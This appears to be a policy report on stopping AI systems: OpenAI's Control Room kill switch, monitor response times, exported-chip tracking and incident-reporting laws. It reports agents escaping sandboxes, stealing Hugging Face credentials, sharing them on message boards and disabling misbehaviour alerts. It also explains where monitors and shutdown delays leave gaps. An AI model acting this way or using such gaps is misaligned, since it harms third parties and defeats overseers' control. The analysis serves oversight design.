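On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number linked to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run). The job attaches this number to every request it sends to the inference engine, the system that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room before it answers. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped and the engine refuses the job's further requests, though the researcher's program keeps running.

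According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI put the control in the engine because research teams write their own programs and change them often, so a stop command in those programs might not work when needed. There are far fewer routes through the engines, and they are much more uniform. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. The agents at Hugging Face on 11 July took one action every 11 seconds, and at that pace they could take about three more during the delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The announcement, which Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) quotes, covers pausing as well as stopping a job, so a false alert need not end the work.

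If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. Outages stop harmless research too, and at 99.9% availability they would total almost nine hours a year. Letting the engines run without Control Room would be worse, because anything that disabled it would also remove the means of stopping a job. Because the engines fail closed, agents that overloaded Control Room, as they did the package service in early July, would stop themselves. When the company announced the system, it had already applied this rule to frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

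Failing closed doesn't help if the stop order never arrives. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system that flags misbehaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A disabled monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report, so OpenAI could extend the principle by having the engines refuse requests from any job whose monitor has not recently confirmed that it is working. Agents should also have no permission to change the alerts that apply to them.

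Control Room also cannot stop a model that runs outside the system, as would happen if someone copied the weights to another company's machines. OpenAI checks continually for such models, according to The Insider. Stopping a model does not undo what its agents have already done. Programs they started on other machines can keep running without the model, and accounts they created remain open, like the 22 that responders had to remove on 20 July. The 35 seconds are therefore only the time it takes to stop a model's output, and containment may take much longer.

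### Testing the rules against July

In August, OpenAI claimed, based on a search of old transcripts, that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In October, the company ran a more realistic test by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. The Tribune reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

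These two figures are hard to reconcile with the timeline in the technical report. About 77 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first extraction of secrets from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after the first access would have given about 76 hours' warning, and OpenAI probably had little reason to give the lower figure of 30. OpenAI may be counting from a later escape, perhaps on the night of 9 July, in which case either the monitors did not flag the earlier access or the replay did not include it. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

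Even 30 hours would have been enough under the new rules. Responders would have had half an hour to clear the alert. Since it was real, they should have been unable to clear it and so paused the runs more than 29 hours before the breach. The rules would also have shortened the response on 19 July if the alert counted as severe. Responders would have had to pause the runs by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43.

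The rules would have been too slow if the first alert had come later. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent obtained secrets from a Hugging Face machine. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, working credentials were on the message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. If a page had gone out at 04:38, the deadline for pausing would have been 05:08, four minutes after the credentials were on the board. If the notification had also taken its full 30 minutes, the deadline would have been 05:38. By then, pausing the first run would no longer have been enough, because any agent that could read the board might have had the credentials.

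Detection time adds to this delay. In the most sensitive work, OpenAI's reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn, a continuous stretch of work that can be long. The company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If checks ran exactly every 30 minutes, a 26-minute step starting at a random moment would have a 13% chance of falling entirely between two of them. If each stage took as long as the rules allow, about an hour and a half would pass between a dangerous action and the pause.

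Responses can be faster than the limits. In September, human review began 18 minutes after the escape. At that speed, a responder on 11 July would have had eight minutes to understand the situation and stop the run before the credentials were shared. That is possible, but an automatic stop would have been much safer. Without a human decision, detection at the September speed and the 35-second shutdown would have taken less than 16 minutes in total. The 30-minute rule suits early signs of trouble, such as an agent outside its sandbox, when there is still time to investigate. Once an agent has stolen credentials or is attacking someone else's system, the run should stop before the investigation begins.

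All of this assumes that the monitors recognise the behaviour. In July that would have been fairly easy, because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that monitoring depends partly on this, giving the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, the 30-minute deadline will start later or not at all.

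The system has some protection against this. The quick detectors examine patterns inside the model rather than its words, but the largest training runs and internal coding work skip them and go straight to the reviewing model. The reviewing model examines the agent's tool use as well as its reasoning. In sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network records, which show a connection to the internet whether or not the agent mentions it. An alert based on these records should start the deadline on its own. Otherwise, a plausible explanation in the agent's reasoning could delay the page.

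It is uncertain how well these protections would work against a model that conceals its intentions. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research test its safety systems for three weeks, and they found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина. The September alert is better evidence than the July replay because nobody had tuned the monitors on the September incident beforehand.

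## Exported AI chips: tamper reports with no responder on site

OpenAI can stop its research jobs quickly because the models run on its own machines, but the maker of an exported AI chip has no such control. The chip is in the buyer's building, where walls and locks delay inspectors. The buyer also installs the monitoring software and can remove it. The seller and the US government, who worry most about misuse, are in another country.

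Their main worry is diversion, in which a restricted chip reaches a user or country the US government has not approved, usually in China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions two recent prosecutions. In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China.

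### How a chip proves what it is

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's monitoring service for its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). Data centre operators install a small program that sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to NVIDIA's cloud service. The program also handles attestation, the cryptographic proof of what a device is running.

NVIDIA explains that the program first collects measurements of the GPU's firmware (its built-in software) and settings. The GPU signs them using a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. The program then sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA produced when it built the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the operator sees on a dashboard. The check runs daily or on demand.

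The operator controls the program but not the signing key inside the chip. Altering a measurement would invalidate the signature, so reports are hard to fake, but the operator can easily stop them altogether. A pass is strong evidence that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered, but it doesn't show where the GPU is or who is using it. A failure is weaker evidence of tampering, because outdated firmware also fails the check and the operator may simply have postponed an update.

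According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. GPUs from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the widely used H100, send their readings without that proof.

### How a chip proves where it is

The most common proposal for checking location is to time a reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which responds with its authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives *t* seconds after the signal left, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

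*d* ≤ *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its reply after 3 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 450 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can slow a reply down, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up.

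A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. If a congested network delays a compliant chip's reply to 20 milliseconds, the delay is consistent with the chip being in either Malaysia or Shenzhen. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University research centre's estimate of 20 miles at best. It also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Either level of accuracy would distinguish most countries, but not two data centres in the same city.

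The method needs little new equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world with good accuracy, and argues that NVIDIA would only need to update its firmware. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, so Fleet Intelligence's lack of attestation for H100s is probably a limit of the product rather than the hardware.

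NVIDIA promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location, but its technical description doesn't explain how the tool does this. The dashboard groups GPUs by the site where the operator enrolled them. If the location is only what the operator entered, it is weak evidence against that operator. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that locations reported by the device are easy to fake.

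### What a missing report shows

A GPU may stop reporting because a smuggler unplugged it, or because of a power cut, a network fault, maintenance or a careless software update. Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, so their chips never report.

The length of the silence helps to separate these cases. Suppose 1,000 honest GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 fall silent every day, and half of those still silent come back each following day. One day a smuggler also removes 100 GPUs, which stay silent. (The fleet size is roughly the number that NVIDIA says its tool covers, and the other figures are invented.) Of the 1,100 GPUs that fall silent that day, only 9% are stolen. A week later, about eight of the honest ones are still silent, so 93% of the GPUs still silent from that day are stolen.

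If the seller reported every GPU that had been silent for a week, it would send about 2,850 false reports a year. Waiting two weeks would cut that to about 22. Some GPUs break permanently, so the seller would also need repair records to rule them out.

Tamper reports don't catch a chip that a smuggler diverts before installation, because the chip never sends a first report. The seller can detect that it is missing only by setting a deadline for each new GPU to enroll and comparing the serial numbers sold with those enrolled.

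### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century.

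The bill's reporting duty is now much looser than in the original version, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published. Representative Huizenga (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, offered a revised text in June 2026 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Eastland's sources said the measure had changed very little in the last round of negotiations, though the final wording may still differ from the June text. Both versions send reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

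| Question | Original bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Anyone with an export licence for the chips | The Commerce Department decides |
| What triggers a report? | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern, including evidence of tampering |
| How quickly? | "Promptly" | After a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism |
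| Is the duty certain? | Yes, within 180 days of enactment | No, the final rule "may include" it |
| When is the rule due? | Within 180 days | Within a year |

The June version improves the trigger by making the failure to confirm itself a reason for a report. Under the original bill, a seller that received no signal from a chip had no credible information and so nothing to report. The effect of the change depends on how long a "reasonable time" is. The example above suggests that waiting two weeks would prevent most false reports caused by faults. The Commerce Department could set a much shorter limit for evidence of tampering, which is less likely to have an innocent cause.

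Under the text, a seller could use inspections at the buyer's site, declarations by a US-controlled operator that all its chips are present, timed replies, or another method that the Commerce Department accepts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that site inspections would work for data centres without an outside connection. The requirement covers chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect, so it seems to leave out the large number already abroad unless they are transferred again. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that the deadlines are too long, and they do look long for an industry that releases a new generation of chips every year or two.

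Meanwhile, BIS has since 19 November required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final user belongs to a US-headquartered company. Exporters must report those exempt sales to BIS by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS may therefore not learn of a sale made on 1 December until 4 January. The report covers only what the exporter sold and to whom, not where the chips are now.

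The new rule also covers chips that stay in place. A data centre anywhere in the world needs authorisation before it provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips supply, even if the customer changes after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already providing such access must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. A location check can't detect a breach because the chip never moves, so BIS has to rely on the data centre's customer records.

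### What NVIDIA will require

On 30 November, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing on smuggling, NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent GPUs to others) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also continue to check sites after delivery. A reseller with business in Malaysia told Martin that the compliance rules were another hurdle for honest customers, but that it would gladly adopt the tool if doing so helped with approval.

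The announcement omits details a responder would need. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA gave no start date, did not list the GPUs covered, and did not say whether BIS would see the data outside audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who don't comply.

Until recently, the industry doubted that tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing,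 but the November announcement makes his account easier to believe.

### One alert, from the data centre to the inspector

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 GPUs in a Malaysian data centre stop reporting one night. Fleet Intelligence sends alerts by email or chat to customers who ask for them, so the first people who could receive one work for the data centre's operator, which may itself be the smuggler. NVIDIA runs the service and could watch for GPUs that stop reporting, but it has not announced a team that does so.

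| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs miss the daily check | Operator | Repair the fault, or hide the theft | 1 day |
| Seller asks for an explanation | Seller | Refuse support and further sales | 14 days |
| BIS opens an investigation | BIS | Demand records and refuse licences | 60 days |
| Someone visits the site | Inspectors, if the operator or host country lets them in | Count and test the GPUs | 30 days |

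These delays add up to 105 days. Only the 60-day delay has a basis in a legal text, and only indirectly. The Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the bill, which still needed House approval. The bill would not apply to an automatic report from a chip, and the June text of the Chip Security Act sets no time limit for BIS to respond.

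The seller can act sooner than BIS but may be reluctant to accuse a customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, was a major NVIDIA customer. A fixed deadline for telling BIS would make the decision easier, since the seller could say the law required the report.

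FDD Action (2026), which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that BIS can't keep up with diversion unless technology helps companies report it. Better reports would show inspectors where to look, but BIS would still need people to follow them up. If one officer could close 100 cases a year, the 2,850 false reports from the one-week rule would alone occupy more than 28 officers for a year. With the two-week rule, one officer could handle the false reports in about three months.

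Once inside, inspectors can work quickly by checking a random sample. If 100 of 1,000 GPUs are missing and the inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one missing GPU. They should have each chosen GPU sign a new message, since a label on a box doesn't prove the GPU is there. Rehman's other criticism matters here because the bill allows "periodic" inspections, and an operator who knows the date can borrow GPUs for the day. Rehman recommends random visits at short notice, which would prevent this.

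By day 105 the stolen GPUs are long gone, since a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes about four hours. The inspectors can confirm the theft and help block the next sale. That is useful against smugglers who need repeated deliveries, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the chips they already have.

Unlike the harm from stolen files, though, the harm from stolen chips builds up gradually. If a GPU works for four years, 105 days is only 7% of its life. The owner of a hosted model can revoke an account, but at present nobody can switch off stolen chips. If someone at the end of the chain of responders could, even a chain this slow could prevent most of the unauthorised use.

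### Permissions that expire unless renewed

One alternative is to store on each chip a signed permission with an end date, which the chip must regularly renew through a server. Before renewing it, the server checks the chip's attestation and perhaps its location. If the permission expires, the chip stops or runs at a fraction of its normal speed. This pause by default needs no responder on site, and a thief can't prevent it by cutting the network connection, though doing so would block a shutdown command.

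The hard choice is how long a permission should last. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are spread over 1,000 honest sites and request renewal every hour, so a chip that loses contact always has nearly its full permission period left. The table shows what happens if a thief steals 1,000 of them. The numbers of long outages are invented.

| Permission lasts | Longest unauthorised use, in GPU-days | Share of a four-year life | Honest sites shut down each year |
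|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 0.07% | 200 |
| 7 days | 7,000 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 2% | 3 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 6% | 1 |
| No expiry | 1,460,000 | 100% | 0 |

Extending the period from one day to 30 gives the thief about 2% more of the chips' working life and spares 197 honest sites a shutdown. Extending it from 30 days to 90 gives the thief another 4% and spares only two more sites. A month seems about right with these figures. A shorter period might make sense if even a few days of computing could do serious harm, and a longer one if the chips run a hospital.

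The renewal service could also fail. If permissions lasted seven days, an outage of more than a week would shut down all 100,000 GPUs at once. One such outage every 20 years would average 5,000 GPU shutdowns a year, compared with 2,000 from faults at individual sites. Several independent servers or a way to renew by telephone would reduce this risk. Slowing chips down instead of stopping them would make mistakes less harmful.

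Expiry works against chips that stop reporting, but not against chips that report a false location or stay in an approved building while a forbidden customer uses them remotely. Someone still has to find those cases and set the server to refuse renewal.

The Chip Security Act would not introduce such a system. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing limits what a chip does outside a set area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. That overstates the wording, which doesn't stop companies from adding them voluntarily and doesn't change the department's other enforcement powers.

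### Security, trust and sovereignty

NVIDIA opposes any form of remote disabling. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports the company's argument that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips. When NVIDIA presented its monitoring software in December 2025, it stressed that the software could not change how a GPU works. The objection is much stronger against expiring permissions than against location reports, because an intruder in the service that renews permissions could shut down data centres in many countries. Breaking into a reporting service would reveal where the chips are and how busy they are, which is also sensitive.

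Reporting also carries some risk, since operators install the program with full administrator rights and a flaw in it might let an attacker in. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so customers can examine it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the authorities built-in access. Only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is a little unfair because the bill accepts site inspections as an alternative. Still, buyers avoided the Clipper chip because they thought it served someone else's interests, and they could avoid chips that report tampering for the same reason.

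DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly argues that foreign customers may see a tracking mandate as a sign of growing US government control over the technology they buy. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned NVIDIA against tracking features, though China is also where the US government least wants the chips to go. Friendly governments have better grounds for concern, because their citizens also lost Fable 5 when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw it in June. A government may buy its own chips partly to avoid such an interruption, and expiring permissions would expose it to one again.

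Supporters reply that tracking could make exports easier. The June text requires the Commerce Department to consider more flexible export rules for countries whose chips have security mechanisms, so an honest buyer in Malaysia might give up some privacy but get a licence faster. Buyers also have few alternatives for now. FDD Action quotes a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. That advantage may not last, and the June text lets the department waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much.

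If governments ever adopted expiring permissions, they could share control of renewal. Suppose the United States, the buyer's country and a neutral third country each ran a server, and a chip needed a renewal from only one of them. No government could then shut down a buyer's data centre alone, but any of the three could keep a smuggler's chips running. Requiring renewals from two of the three would protect better against smuggling and still prevent any one country from cutting off a chip, though two could do so together.

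## Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

California and the European Union already require developers of AI models to report some incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from January 2027. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days after the developer learns of the incident. The California and New York laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that they probably exclude most of the AI incidents described so far.

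### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report a "critical safety incident". The term includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

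A developer must report an incident that has caused no harm only if a model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The theft of a model's weights would therefore not have to be reported unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

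The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definitions almost word for word. The governor signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance. It gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity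 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Start of the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Code: learning that the company's model was involved |
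| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Recipient's powers | Review the report and pass it to other authorities | The same | Demand information, evaluate the model, order changes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

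If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Their penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the enacted text, the 15-day reporting period starts when the incident is discovered, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as starting when the incident happens. For the Anthropic intrusion that happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, the two start dates are about seven months apart.

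California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. The definition of an incident is not among those it must consider. The EU is phasing in its AI Act until 2028, but the reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies.

### Would the July intrusion have required a report?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The break-in could therefore be a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it fits the law's category for deceptive models.

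The agents certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI, because they often stated plainly in their reasoning what they were doing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. Whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is also a matter of judgment. California therefore arguably required a report, but OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed.

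SB 53 is a better fit for the case of the internal coding agents that turned off alerts in OpenAI's monitoring system. The agents acted directly against the monitoring, and they did so outside a test.

EU law might treat the agents' copying of Hugging Face's data as serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers think the Act does not cover testing at all, because it exempts research. One of the two models in the test was not released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The duty to report the incident may depend on whether the other model was already on sale in the EU.

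The due date depends on what counts as discovery. The table shows when each report would have been due if the reporting period had started with the event in the first column.

| Event | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours (if in force) | EU code, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents on the internet, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| On-call staff find the message board, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
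| Responders open a security incident, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The last row is the most natural reading, because nobody at OpenAI knew before 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The earlier warnings concerned OpenAI's own systems and probably met none of the definitions. If they had met one, a report on the events of 27 June would have reached regulators in New York or Brussels before the agents first took confidential data on 11 July. California's deadline would have been 12 July, a day too late.

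OpenAI appears to have reported to the European Commission within even the shortest of these deadlines. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after it made the connection. Outsiders can't check whether it also reported to California, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

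Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* names two other incidents that OpenAI had not formally reported by mid-September. In one, agents allegedly looked for ways to exploit RubyGems, a public software registry, though OpenAI said it could not confirm this. In the other, agents used a German website as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) links an OpenAI report to the German case, but the Commission spokesman it quotes confirmed only that the Commission had received a report. That report was probably the one about Hugging Face.

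### What the authorities did, and when

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI had shut down the last of the models involved a month earlier. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient.

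In California, Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The suit relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Press accounts mention no claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, which may mean the rule is hard to apply. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

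According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint states that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators of more than 80. A person began to review the 20 September escape within 20 minutes, but the complaint alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the behaviour, until human reviewers intervened. If the alert counted as severe, that was four times as long as OpenAI's August rule gives responders to clear an alert or pause the run. No court has yet tested these allegations.

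None of these authorities could have stopped the agents in July. Reporting to an authority is an additional step to detection, triage, decision and shutdown, and it normally starts after the developer has discovered the problem. The developer is also the one that can end a run or revoke a key. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order either, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have. The AI Office has stronger powers but needs time to use them. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), one industry executive said that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

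The 24-hour rule is a partial exception because the police may be able to protect people a model has put in danger, even though they cannot shut down the model in its data centre.

The RAISE Act also requires each large developer to give the state the names of a main contact and two substitutes. This resembles an on-call list, but the contacts only have to answer enquiries. They don't have to be reachable at night or able to stop a run.

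Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents. The student who spotted the harmful code from the British test could have used a similar portal. But Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, and a report would not automatically reach whoever was running the agent.

### Testing escalation criteria on ten incidents

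In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether such criteria catch the incidents they are meant to. They considered 27 possible criteria from AI law and fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and built a framework from eight of them.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
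| 2. Scope | Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need international coordination? |
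| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An incident leads to one of three decisions. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

The researchers applied these questions to ten incidents to determine at which point each would trigger escalation and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents would have led to escalation: a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, mass-produced sexual deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two would have led to an alert, including one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software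 maintainer who had rejected its work.

The framework excluded the other three cases. One was an alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed, and another involved military targeting. In the third, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework excluded this case because AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it. That fits the framework's purpose, but it means criteria for AI incidents can miss a serious failure to escalate.

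The July intrusion would have met the framework's third criterion for escalation as soon as OpenAI knew it had lost control of the agents, regardless of the damage.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger can work only if someone has the data and someone has defined what counts as an incident and how to rate the harm. OpenAI's difficulties fit this conclusion quite well, since it lacked the data in July and perhaps the definition in May.

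The paper identifies four patterns that lead to missed incidents. The most relevant here is that most triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer may know that weights have leaked without ever learning what the thief did with them. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The definition that Gomez and colleagues quote comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections and also counts property damage after a leak of weights. The definition for company reports is narrower, which strengthens their criticism.

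The rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time, which can understate their combined seriousness. ABC Color reports that independent researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the German website to 3,103 agents. A single edit is trivial, but thousands of agents leaving messages for one another is a serious loss of control. EU rules already require banks to combine incidents with the same root cause.

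Thresholds can also be impossible to test in practice. The AI Act's threshold of "serious harm to a person's health" has no measurable limit. SB 53's figures are precise but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them. The EU's banking rules set measurable limits at a more useful level, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

The last pattern is harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that treats this as an incident would always be triggered. The paper instead proposes reporting unusual rises above a normal level, as banks do with fraud, but developers would first have to agree on what to measure.

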